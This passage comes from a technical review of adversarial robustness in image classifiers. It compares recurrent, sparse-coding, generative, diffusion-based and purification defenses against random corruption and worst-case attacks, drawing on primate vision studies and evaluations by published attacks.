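The lateral network and the network with larger kernels have similar numbers of parameters. Under heavy debris, the lateral network made fewer than half as many errors as the other. With five overlapping digits, its advantage was under two percentage points, and the larger-kernel network outperformed the top-down network. All of the recurrent networks made fewer errors than the controls on noisy images, which surprised the team. They had reasoned that recurrence should not help, because the best linear filter for a feature stays the best when independent noise is added.

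Among the networks trained on heavy debris and tested on clean digits, the larger-kernel network did best, with 0.34% errors. It had learned what the digits look like and had trouble only with the debris, which supports the idea that recurrence helps specifically with occlusion.

The controls match the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. Each feedforward network ran once, while the recurrent ones ran four times, and the comparison included no deeper feedforward network. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) included deeper feedforward networks among the 15 they tested. The 15 also included larger versions of Spoerer and colleagues' architectures and a second family with various lateral and top-down connections. The test images were photographs of eight kinds of object, degraded in 16 ways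 that included clutter, occluding blobs, deleted parts and scrambled spatial frequencies.

Recurrent networks did better than their smaller feedforward counterparts but about as well as feedforward networks of similar size. Accuracy correlated with the number of parameters (r = 0.69), and recurrence had no significant effect after controlling for size. The correlation with size was stronger (r = 0.75) on the harder images, where one would expect recurrence to matter most.

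The two studies may disagree partly because Spoerer and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of damage that they tested, whereas Maniquet and colleagues trained theirs on intact objects. Lateral connections trained without occluders may not learn to compensate for them. Even so, the 2025 results count against the idea that recurrence alone makes a network robust to degradation.

### Delayed responses in primate brains

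Experiments on people and monkeys rely heavily on backward masking, in which the experimenter flashes an object and then immediately a patterned image, the mask. On the usual interpretation, the mask disrupts lateral and feedback processing but spares the first sweep of activity through the visual system, which is already under way. In *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012) started from a model in which feedback strengthens signals weakened by occlusion or low contrast. The model predicted that a mask would impair recognition most when objects were heavily degraded, and their participants showed that pattern.

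Kar et al. (2019) looked for neural evidence of recurrence without deciding in advance which kinds of image need it. They showed 1,320 images to 88 people and two monkeys, who saw each image for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects. They gave the same task to AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images, and the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well on 149 "control" images.

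The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects. They trained a linear classifier for every 10-millisecond interval to identify the object from the recorded activity. The classifiers first matched the monkeys' accuracy at a median of 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images.

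Several checks supported additional processing as the explanation. The neurons began responding to the two sets only 0.17 milliseconds apart. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the team equalized contrast and other low-level properties. This delay also appeared when the monkeys viewed the images without performing a task. Masks impaired recognition of the challenge images more than recognition of the other set when images were shown for 34 to 167 milliseconds, but not when they were shown for 267 milliseconds.

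AlexNet's features accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in the neurons' early responses but less than 20% in later ones. A four-layer recurrent network and feedforward networks with more than 20 layers both predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did. The deeper feedforward networks also failed on fewer challenge images. Kar et al. concluded that additional layers can partly substitute for recurrence. Because they selected the images based on AlexNet's failures, their results show the limits of a shallow network, but not that recurrence is the only way to overcome them.

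The same difficulty affects *Beyond core object recognition*, a human study by Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019). They measured the magnetic fields of 15 people's brains while flashing images of a camel, deer, car or motorcycle for 34 milliseconds, with black circles covering none, 60% or 80% of the object. Object identity became readable from the signals after 79 milliseconds for uncovered objects and 123 milliseconds for those 60% covered. The signal peaked at 139 and 199 milliseconds, respectively. A mask eliminated the late peak for covered objects and impaired people's answers, but had no significant effect when the object was fully visible.

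Rajaei and colleagues' recurrent model matched human accuracy on the covered objects, while AlexNet fell well short. It needed 13 recurrent stages for objects that were 60% covered and 43 for objects that were 80% covered. But the model was a 152-layer feedforward network that the team had redrawn as five layers with loops. They acknowledge that an equally deep feedforward network would do the same, and argue for recurrence because a brain has room for only a few stages.

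The usual reading of the timing evidence, which assigns early activity to the feedforward sweep and late activity to recurrence, is also weakened by the speed of feedback, which can act on the area immediately below within about 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*. Some researchers explain masking without feedback, proposing that the mask's signal travels along a faster channel and catches up with the target's. Rajaei and colleagues consider this unlikely because their mask left fully visible objects unaffected. Even so, the delays and the masking effects together make a good case that primates use extra processing, probably recurrent, to recognize degraded objects.

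### From random damage to the worst case

The step from there to adversarial robustness is harder to justify. Debris, noise and occluders come from a process D that knows nothing of the network's parameters θ, while an attacker chooses the perturbation δ using those parameters. The two kinds of test measure different quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{error}(f_\theta(D(x)))\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{error}(f_\theta(x+\delta))$$

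Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from a nearly flat decision boundary. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes each of the 3,072 values by about 25 levels out of 255, which makes the image visibly grainy. The noise has a total length of about 5.5, 11 times the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of that length is in directions that don't affect the label. The component toward the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so changing the label takes a five-standard-deviation event, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can change the label every time with a perturbation of length just over 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per value, which leaves the image looking untouched.

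Fewer errors under random noise do not imply that a network's decision boundary is farther from the images. They would if the boundary were flat everywhere, but a trained network's boundary curves, and random noise seldom moves an image in the few directions where the boundary is closest. Accuracy under occlusion is even less informative, because covering 60% of an object changes the image far more than any bound ε would allow an attacker to change it.

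Lateral connections can also reduce random noise by averaging it out, but this does not protect against an attack. Suppose a unit averages its own input with those of its eight neighbors. If each of the nine inputs carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/3. An attacker can instead shift all nine inputs by ε in the same direction, which shifts the average by the full ε. Connections that have learned to fill in a hidden part of an object from its visible parts also give an attacker a new target, since a small change to the visible parts may make the network fill in the hidden part incorrectly.

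In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) found such a split between noise and attack in one small network. Each layer adjusted its activity using an error signal, the difference between the activity of the layer below and a prediction of that activity. When training set the strength of this correction, it grew with the amount of noise in the images, evidently because it helped. The team then set the strengths by hand, unrolled the network for ten steps and measured the median perturbation needed to fool it. With error correction alone, the network was about as easy to fool as a static one. Top-down predictive feedback made it harder to fool, but adding error correction to the feedback slightly reduced robustness. The researchers suggest that the error signal emphasizes the perturbation because the network never learned to predict it.

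### Competition in sparse coding networks

Sparse coding gives lateral connections a specific job. The network describes an image x as a sum of a few features from a large set. If the columns of a matrix Φ are features of length 1 and a holds their activities, the network looks for the a that minimizes

$$E(a) = \tfrac12\|x - \Phi a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) searches for this minimum through inhibition between units. Each unit has an internal state u, and the network repeats

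$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\big(\Phi^{\top}x - u - (\Phi^{\top}\Phi - I)\,a\big), \qquad a = S_\lambda(u)$$

where S_λ sets states between −λ and λ to zero and moves all others toward zero by λ. The term Φᵀx drives a unit according to how well its feature matches the image. The next terms let the state decay and inhibit the unit in proportion to how much its feature overlaps with those of other active units.

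For example, take two features with an overlap of 0.9 and an image identical to the first. A static layer would give responses of 1 and 0.9, as if both features were present. Under LCA with λ = 0.1, the first unit settles at 0.9 and inhibits the second by 0.81. The second unit's state falls to 0.09, below the threshold, so only the unit for the correct feature stays active.

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) argued in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* that this competition also protects against adversarial perturbations. All the images that produce the same response in one unit form a surface. This surface is flat for a unit that computes a weighted sum and then applies its own nonlinearity, but inhibition from other units bends it outward in the direction of the unit's preferred feature. The most efficient perturbation runs perpendicular to the surface, so an attacker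 has to add something resembling the preferred feature, which a person is more likely to notice. In their experiments, sparse coding networks resisted perturbations better than networks without competition.

The geometry describes single units, and several units together can behave differently. Once the set S of active units stops changing, the derivative of their settled activities with respect to the image is

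$$\frac{da_S}{dx} = (\Phi_S^{\top}\Phi_S)^{-1}\,\Phi_S^{\top}$$

The inverse is large when active features overlap. If both units in the example are active, a perturbation of length r along the difference between their features changes a static layer's responses by about 0.22r each, in opposite directions. It changes the settled LCA activities by about 2.24r each, ten times as much. Competition separates similar features by magnifying their differences, which an attacker can exploit. The gradient is easy to compute for active units but is zero for silent ones, so an attack may miss a small change that would activate a silent unit.

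White-box tests are therefore needed to determine whether the protection outweighs the magnification. In the first such test with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022), in *LCANets*, replaced the first layer of convolutional networks with an LCA layer. The resulting networks were considerably more accurate than standard ones on corrupted images, but the team found that, contrary to earlier hopes, sparse coding layers are not very robust to white-box attacks. They did report gains when they put an LCA layer in front of an adversarially trained network.

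In *LCANets++* (2023), Dibbo, Moore and colleagues used LCA in several layers to classify audio and reported better robustness than standard networks and the original LCANets. Their white-box test was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, so the result needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks. LCANets are therefore the clearest example, among the systems with lateral recurrence, of robustness to corruption that did not carry over to attacks.

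### Adversarial images and primate vision

Recurrence might still explain why primates resist adversarial images, however it affects artificial networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled many static networks at once, then showed the perturbed images to people for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask. People chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They made more errors than when the same perturbations were turned upside down, a control for the loss of image quality. When an image showed neither of the two objects, the perturbation shifted people's guesses toward the label the attacker had chosen.

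If masks cut recurrent processing short, this result fits the biological argument. But longer viewing also allows eye movements and deliberate attention, so recurrence within the visual cortex is only one possible source of the correction. The perturbations came from networks, so the attack did not target the later processing.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to attacking a visual system directly in *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*. They developed a way to make small perturbations that target neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, and found that the neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. The monkeys' neurons have all their natural lateral and feedback connections, so the result counts against the idea that recurrence makes each neuron's response exceptionally stable. The monkeys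 might still identify the object correctly, because the areas that read out the responses combine many neurons and may tolerate errors in some of them. The networks in the comparison also got their robustness from training and compute their answers in one pass.

Two systems can be similarly robust and still categorize images differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained static classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice with at least 85% accuracy.

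Because the two classifiers always disagreed, exactly one of them matched each human choice, so their average agreement with people had to be about 50%. A classifier with humanlike boundaries would still have scored well above that average, and none did. This constraint does not apply to the 17 other robust classifiers tested, which were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with participants more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only near its training images, and their pictures were not confined to that region.

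Recurrence has not made networks categorize objects as people do, either. Maniquet and colleagues compared how people and networks confused objects with one another. Among recurrent networks, the larger ones made less humanlike mistakes (r = −0.84). Feedforward networks did not show this trend, and one of them, VGG16, matched people best. Sharing a wiring principle with the visual cortex therefore does not guarantee that a network places its category boundaries where people do, let alone that it keeps them as far from the image as people do.

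## Classifiers that generate an image for each class and compare

A generative classifier has a separate model of how the images in each class look. It fits every model to the input and picks the class whose model fits best. The label therefore depends directly on the reconstructions, whereas a sparse coding network reconstructs its input but uses later layers to classify it.

### Classification by Bayes' rule

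Most static classifiers are discriminative. They learn p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, and can ignore anything in the image that does not help to separate the classes. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability density of images within class y, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x|c)\,p(c)}$$

Here p(y) is the share of all images that belong to class y. The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y)p(y).

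Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an image has a log-likelihood, log p(x|y), of −1,000 as a cat and −1,003 as a dog. The difference of 3 gives "cat" a probability of 95%. A second image with log-likelihoods of −5,000 and −5,003 would also get 95%, although it resembles neither animal. A generative classifier can reject the second image because its log-likelihoods are so low. This check isn't available to a discriminative classifier, which computes only p(y|x).

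To change the label from "cat" to "dog", an attacker has to make the dog model fit the image better than the cat model does. If both models are accurate, the image must then look more like a dog than a cat. This argument requires the models to be accurate on the slightly altered images an attacker can produce as well as on natural ones.

### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, with a classifier called analysis by synthesis (ABS). MNIST is a set of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each of the ten digits, the team trained a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network turns an image into a distribution over a short latent vector z, and its decoder network G turns z back into an image. Training maximizes a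 lower bound on log p(x|y), which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes latent distributions that differ from a standard normal.

An encoder is itself a neural network that perturbations can fool. ABS therefore uses the encoders only in training and replaces them at test time with a search. For each digit y, it does the following:

1. It decodes 8,000 random latent vectors and keeps the one that explains the image best.
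2. From there, it improves z with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It records the final value as the score for y.

Apart from a constant, the score is

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_y(z) - x\|^2 - \frac12\|z\|^2\Big]$$

The first term measures how far the image is from the decoder's best reconstruction, and the second penalizes unusual latent vectors. For a photograph of a 7, the "7" decoder can produce a 7 with the right slant and thickness, while the "1" decoder can at best produce a slanted 1 without the top bar.

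ABS then turns the scores into probabilities with a modified Bayes' rule. It multiplies each score by a constant α, exponentiates it and adds a small number η before normalizing. When no digit fits, η is larger than all the exponentials and every label gets a probability near 10%. Schott and colleagues tested this by changing random noise until the classifier was at least 90% confident that it was a particular digit. An ordinary convolutional network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network both reached that confidence on unrecognizable images, but ABS did not.

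A variant, Binary ABS, first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1. It also multiplies each digit's score by a learned factor between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy.

### A bound on how fast the scores can change

The classifier computes each class's score from the distance between the input and the image generated for that class. A perturbation of L2 size ε can change this distance by at most ε, whereas the layers of a static network can amplify a small change.

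Let r be the distance from the clean image to its reconstruction by the correct decoder, and let d be the distance to the nearest image that any other decoder can produce. After the perturbation, the old reconstruction is at most r + ε away and the nearest image of another class is at least d − ε away. If the penalty on z is left out, the correct class still wins as long as r + ε < d − ε, which gives

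$$\varepsilon < \frac{d - r}{2}$$

With r = 3 and d = 5, for example, no perturbation smaller than 1 can change the label. The penalty on z reduces this guarantee slightly. On the MNIST test images, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guarantee of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method.

These are lower bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so they do not depend on the strength of any attack. However, finding d requires a search for the closest image the other decoders can produce, and a search that misses it overestimates d and hence the guarantee. This error is probably small, because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions, and the team got nearly the same averages with different random seeds. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's own search will find a fit on the perturbed image at least as good as the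 old one.

### Attacks designed for the search

Schott and colleagues wrote that gradients cannot be computed for ABS because of its structure, and acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients from the model's scores instead.

A simple formula for the gradient does exist if the search has found the best latent vector, z\*. At that point a small change in z has no first-order effect on the score, so only the direct dependence on x remains:

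$$\nabla_x\,\ell_y(x) = \frac{G_y(z^*) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The attacker raises the score of a wrong digit by moving the image toward that digit's reconstruction. The attacker does not need to unroll the 50 steps of the search to do this, and the gradient does not shrink as the search gets longer.

The team's own attack, Latent Descent, finds the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way toward that digit's reconstruction, and repeats until the label changes. It then searches along the line back to the original image for the smallest change that still changes the label. The attack raises the wrong digit's score without directly lowering the correct one's, so a version that used the gradients of both scores might find smaller perturbations.

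The team also used attacks that need only the final label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. A new attack, Pointwise, minimizes the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. It adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one by one as long as the label stays wrong.

For each image, the team kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Each cell in the table gives the median size of these perturbations, followed by accuracy within the stated bound.

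| Model | L2, ε = 1.5 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L0, ε = 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network with binary input | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS did best under the L2 bound, which is consistent with its score being based on L2 distance. Its accuracy was only 8% under the L∞ bound, which allows each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.3. Changing them all by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, more than three times the median L2 length needed to fool ABS.

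Binary ABS did much better under the L∞ bound, but much of the gain came from rounding the pixels. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5, and it raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. The adversarially trained network had the highest accuracy at ε = 0.3, the bound for which Mądry and colleagues had trained it. At a bound of 0.35, Binary ABS would have been more accurate.

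The adversarially trained network performed poorly under the other two bounds. Under L2, a gradient attack needed a median perturbation of 4.8 to fool it, but the Boundary Attack needed only 1.4. The next most effective attack, Pointwise, needed 1.9, so without the Boundary Attack the network would have looked more robust than it was.

For ABS, the best attacks found perturbations with a median length of 2.3, while the guaranteed minimum averaged 0.69. A better attack could therefore lower the measured robustness considerably, but not to zero. The altered digits looked different from those that fooled the other networks. Many seemed to be halfway between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too.

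ABS is the clearest example so far of a search at test time that moves the decision boundary away from the image, though only for digits. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly. It also needs a separate decoder and search for each class, which makes it slow and hard to extend to more classes.

### Deep Bayes and its re-evaluation

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma introduced a faster generative classifier, deep Bayes, in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018). At test time, it keeps the encoder and runs no optimization. For each class, it samples ten latent vectors from the encoder and averages how well they explain the image and the label.

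The team compared several ways of connecting the image x, the label y and the latent vector z. In the variant that usually resisted attacks best, z generates the image and the label separately:

$$p(x, y, z) = p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z)$$

Photographs were difficult for these classifiers, as they had been for ABS. Two of the generative variants classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore ran many of their tests on only airplanes and frogs, where accuracy on clean images exceeded 90%. For all ten classes, they modeled the distribution of features from VGG16, a trained static network, instead of pixels, which raised accuracy on clean images to about 90%.

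The team also checked for gradient masking. On airplanes and frogs, with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), the best variant had 83.9% accuracy under PGD and 95.2% under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the scores. Perturbations transferred from other networks were also weaker than PGD. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

Another of their results suggests that PGD had not found the strongest perturbations. On MNIST, with bounds up to 0.3, the same variant had 30.78% accuracy under PGD but 4.97% under a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. Attacks this similar should give closer results if both have converged.

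Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked this variant again as one of 13 published defenses. The variant's score for each class adds four terms: one for how well the latent vector reconstructs the image, one for how well it predicts the label, and two for the probability of the latent vector. A detector then rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual.

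Tramèr and colleagues first tried random perturbations, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The drop came from variation in the classifier's scores rather than from the perturbations. With ten latent samples, the scores varied so much that the classifier mislabeled even an unperturbed test image 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone who kept submitting the same image would eventually get a wrong label. To find perturbations that worked reliably, the researchers used 100 samples during the attack and tested the results with the original ten.

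They then compared the four terms across classes and found that only the label term mattered, because the others hardly varied from class to class. PGD on the label term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (ε = 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). The detector caught only 20% of the perturbed images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

For CIFAR-10, an even simpler attack worked every time. The attackers chose a clean image from another class and perturbed the input until its VGG16 features matched those of the chosen image. Everything after the feature extractor, including the detector, then received nearly the same features as it would from a real image of the wrong class.

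The reconstruction term matters little in this variant because the image decoder receives z but not the label, so it can reconstruct a cat equally well while the system is scoring "dog". The class is determined by the network that predicts the label from z, which is an ordinary discriminative classifier. Deep Bayes therefore made little use of its generative model to classify images.

ABS has neither a label network nor a feature extractor, and its scores depend mainly on class-specific reconstructions. Neither attack applies to it directly. Tramèr and colleagues left readers to work out whether their attacks would carry over to ABS.

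### Why likelihood is a poor class score for photographs

The low accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be a sign that the generative models were too weak. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, argued that the problem lies in the training objective, which splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x, y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x)$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the image, and the second is the number needed to describe the label once the image is known. A model that ignores the label and guesses uniformly among C classes needs log₂ C bits for the second part, or about 3.3 bits with ten classes.

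Fetaya and colleagues' models needed about 3.5 bits to encode each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or more than 10,000 bits in total. Learning to classify perfectly would reduce that total by 0.03%. Modeling grass or fur slightly better could reduce it far more, so the training objective rewards correct classification only weakly.

The team tested this with flow models, invertible networks that compute an exact likelihood. A model trained only for likelihood classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2%, but encoding the images then took 3.54 bits per value, up from 3.47. On MNIST, the added loss raised accuracy from 96.9% to 99.0%.

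Wrong labels are also hard to detect from the likelihood. A classifier can assign 99.999% probability to one of ten labels if the image's log-likelihood under that label is about 20 bits higher than under each of the others. Log-likelihoods differ by much more than that between ordinary images, so an image paired with the wrong label does not stand out.

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifiers together with a detector that rejected images of low likelihood. A gradient attack adapted to the detector rarely fooled both. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 bound of 33/255 (about a quarter of the usual 0.5), it fooled the classifier on at least 99% of images, but only 3% to 6% of the perturbed images escaped detection. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled the classifier and escaped detection on every image. An evaluation with the gradient attack alone would have badly overestimated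 the defense.

On MNIST, the same Boundary Attack failed on every image. The attack starts from a real image of another class and moves toward the original, so the team examined blends between pairs of images. The detector rejected at least one blend on 99.5% of the paths between two digits. On CIFAR-10, it rejected none of the blends, even though it rejected 21.4% of the real test images. The CIFAR-10 blends also had slightly higher likelihoods on average than real photographs.

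The team put MNIST digits on grayscale CIFAR-10 images to test whether the background detail in photographs caused the difference. The digits remained easy to classify, and a flow model trained with the added classification loss reached 98% accuracy. But blends between two of these images again had likelihoods as high as real ones. The failure therefore occurs even when the classes are easy to tell apart, as long as most of the likelihood concerns detail unrelated to the class, such as the texture behind a digit or the pose of a cat.

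Better density models would help, but they cannot guarantee robustness. Fetaya and colleagues proved this with a constructed example. In a version with 3,072 dimensions, 99.9% of class A lies in a thin shell between radii 1 and 1.01, and the other 0.1% is inside the ball of radius 1. Almost all of class B lies far away, but one millionth of it is inside the ball. A point in the ball is therefore 1,000 times more likely to belong to A than to B.

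Suppose a model represents B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. In so many dimensions, nearly all of that ball's volume is in the shell, so the model puts only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of A's probability in the inner ball and labels points there as B with near certainty. The model's distribution is still very close to the true one, because so little data lies in the inner ball. But an attacker can move almost any example of A into the inner ball with a perturbation of at most 0.01. This makes the label wrong and raises the likelihood, so a detector that uses likelihood would not flag the example.

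### A diffusion model as the classifier

Diffusion models generate far better photographs than the autoencoders in ABS. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model as the classifier, whereas other defenses use one to clean an image before a separate classifier labels it.

Training mixes an image with Gaussian noise n at a noise level t, giving xₜ = √αₜ x + σₜ n, and teaches a network to predict the noise. If the network also receives a class label y, its average squared error is

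$$D_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n,t}\big[w_t\,\|n_\theta(x_t, t, y) - n\|^2\big]$$

where wₜ weights the noise levels. Apart from a small constant, −D_y(x) is a lower bound on log p(x|y). If the bound is tight and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{-D_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{-D_c(x)}}$$

To classify a photograph, the system adds noise to it, predicts the noise given each label in turn ("cat", "dog" and so on), and picks the label with the smallest error. This would take a separate network run for every combination of class and noise level, so Chen and colleagues trained a modified network to predict the noise for all ten classes at once.

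This diffusion classifier labeled 93.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, largely overcoming the low accuracy of earlier generative classifiers. Under attack at ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 35.94%. Generative training can evidently produce an accurate classifier without making it robust, since two other generative or partly generative classifiers in the comparison had more than 95% accuracy on clean images but 0% under the same bound.

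The team argued that a perfect diffusion model would not have this weakness. They derived the network with the smallest possible error on a given set of images and found that the resulting classifier compares the input with a weighted average of the real images in each class. It had 100% accuracy under attack, but the set included the test images with their correct labels. A perturbed test image is normally much closer to its own clean copy than to any image of another class, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on images the model has not seen.

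### The likelihood-maximization step

The trained network had much larger errors on adversarial images than the ideal one. Chen and colleagues therefore added a step that adjusts the input before classification:

$$\min_{\hat x}\; \mathbb{E}_{n,t}\big[w_t\,\|n_\theta(\hat x_t, t) - n\|^2\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \eta$$

This version of the error uses no label, since the correct one is unknown. Reducing it moves the image toward regions to which the diffusion model assigns high probability for photographs in general. The system takes five gradient steps and changes no value by more than η = 8/255. In tests on 100 images, a smaller limit left some images near their adversarial starting points, while a larger one lowered accuracy again, probably because it let images move into another class.

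With this step, accuracy under attack rose from 35.94% to 75.67%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 89.85%. Most of the gain does not depend on generative classification, since an ordinary static classifier with the same step in front of it reached 71.68% accuracy under attack.

In 2024, the full system scored 75.67%, compared with 70.90% for an adversarially trained network on the same 512 images. Static networks have since reached 73.71% and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The diffusion classifier no longer has a clear lead, because with only 512 images, sampling error alone is nearly four percentage points in either direction.

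The defense compares better with adversarial training when the attacker uses a kind of perturbation the defender did not expect. At an L2 bound of 0.5, it kept 82.03% accuracy, compared with 69.73% for the network adversarially trained for the L∞ bound. Under an attack that slightly shifts parts of the image, it kept 89.45%, compared with 2.93% for that network. Like ABS, the defense was not fitted to one type of bound, although a network trained specifically for L2 perturbations did better under the L2 bound, with 84.77%.

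### How far the gradient checks go

An attacker can differentiate through the diffusion classifier directly, so the 35.94% comes from a standard white-box attack. The 75.67% comes from an attack using BPDA with the identity function, because each likelihood-maximization step uses a gradient, and differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory.

To check this approximation, they computed the exact gradient for a version with a single likelihood-maximization step. Accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under BPDA. The difference is two images out of 512, so BPDA was an adequate substitute for one step. Memory limits prevented the same check with five steps.

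Another attack searched for adversarial images that already had a low unconditional error, because the five steps might then leave them unchanged. It was weaker than BPDA, leaving accuracy at 77.54%. Gradients for the same image also varied little from run to run, which is evidence against randomness as the main source of the robustness.

The design's use of randomness still calls for caution. Each of the five steps estimates the error from a single random noise level instead of averaging over all noise levels. Chen and colleagues introduced this to save computation and found that it also greatly improved measured robustness. They explain that the randomness smooths out local extrema, but it can also make an attack less effective without moving the decision boundary.

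The agreement at one step may not hold at five, because BPDA with the identity function weakens as a loop gets longer, as it did on Du and colleagues' 1,500-step purifier. Checkpointing made an exact attack on that purifier possible. Since the purifier also follows a gradient at every step, checkpointing should work for all five steps here.

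## Projecting inputs onto the outputs of GANs and autoencoders

Analysis by synthesis trains a separate decoder for each digit because it uses the reconstructions to determine the label. A simpler design trains one generative model on images of every class, replaces the input with the closest image the model can produce, and passes the result to an ordinary static classifier. The generative model only cleans the image, so it can protect a classifier that someone else has already trained.

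### The manifold argument

A manifold is a smooth set, usually curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, and Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.
2. An adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the manifold, where the classifier has seen no training examples.
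3. A generative model trained on clean images can describe the manifold.
4. Moving an input to the nearest point on the manifold therefore removes the perturbation but keeps the content, and the classifier labels the result correctly.

Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 20 dimensions for a class of photographs supports the claim about dimensions.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested whether perturbed images leave the manifold. They trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that computes an exact probability for an image, on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then attacked a static classifier with perturbations of up to 8/255. The perturbed images typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude below those of clean ones. To detect such images, they ranked each new image by probability among N training images. If T of the training images are no more probable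 than the new image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), which is close to zero when nearly all of the training images are more probable.

In this experiment, random noise also pushed images out of the training distribution, but it did not harm accuracy in the same way. Leaving that distribution therefore does not by itself explain the wrong labels. The attacks targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep the images' probability high. When Fetaya and colleagues later attacked a classifier and a likelihood detector together, they fooled both on every CIFAR-10 image.

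### What a perfect projection would remove

A flat manifold shows what the argument gets right. Suppose a generator's outputs fill a flat 49-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and let P be the matrix that projects onto it. For a clean image x in the subspace,

$$P(x+\delta) = x + P\delta$$

so the classifier sees only the part of the perturbation that lies along the subspace. For noise in a random direction, that part has on average 49/784 of the squared length, so about a quarter of the length survives. An attacker who knows about the projection can choose a δ that lies entirely within the subspace. Then Pδ = δ, and the projection removes nothing.

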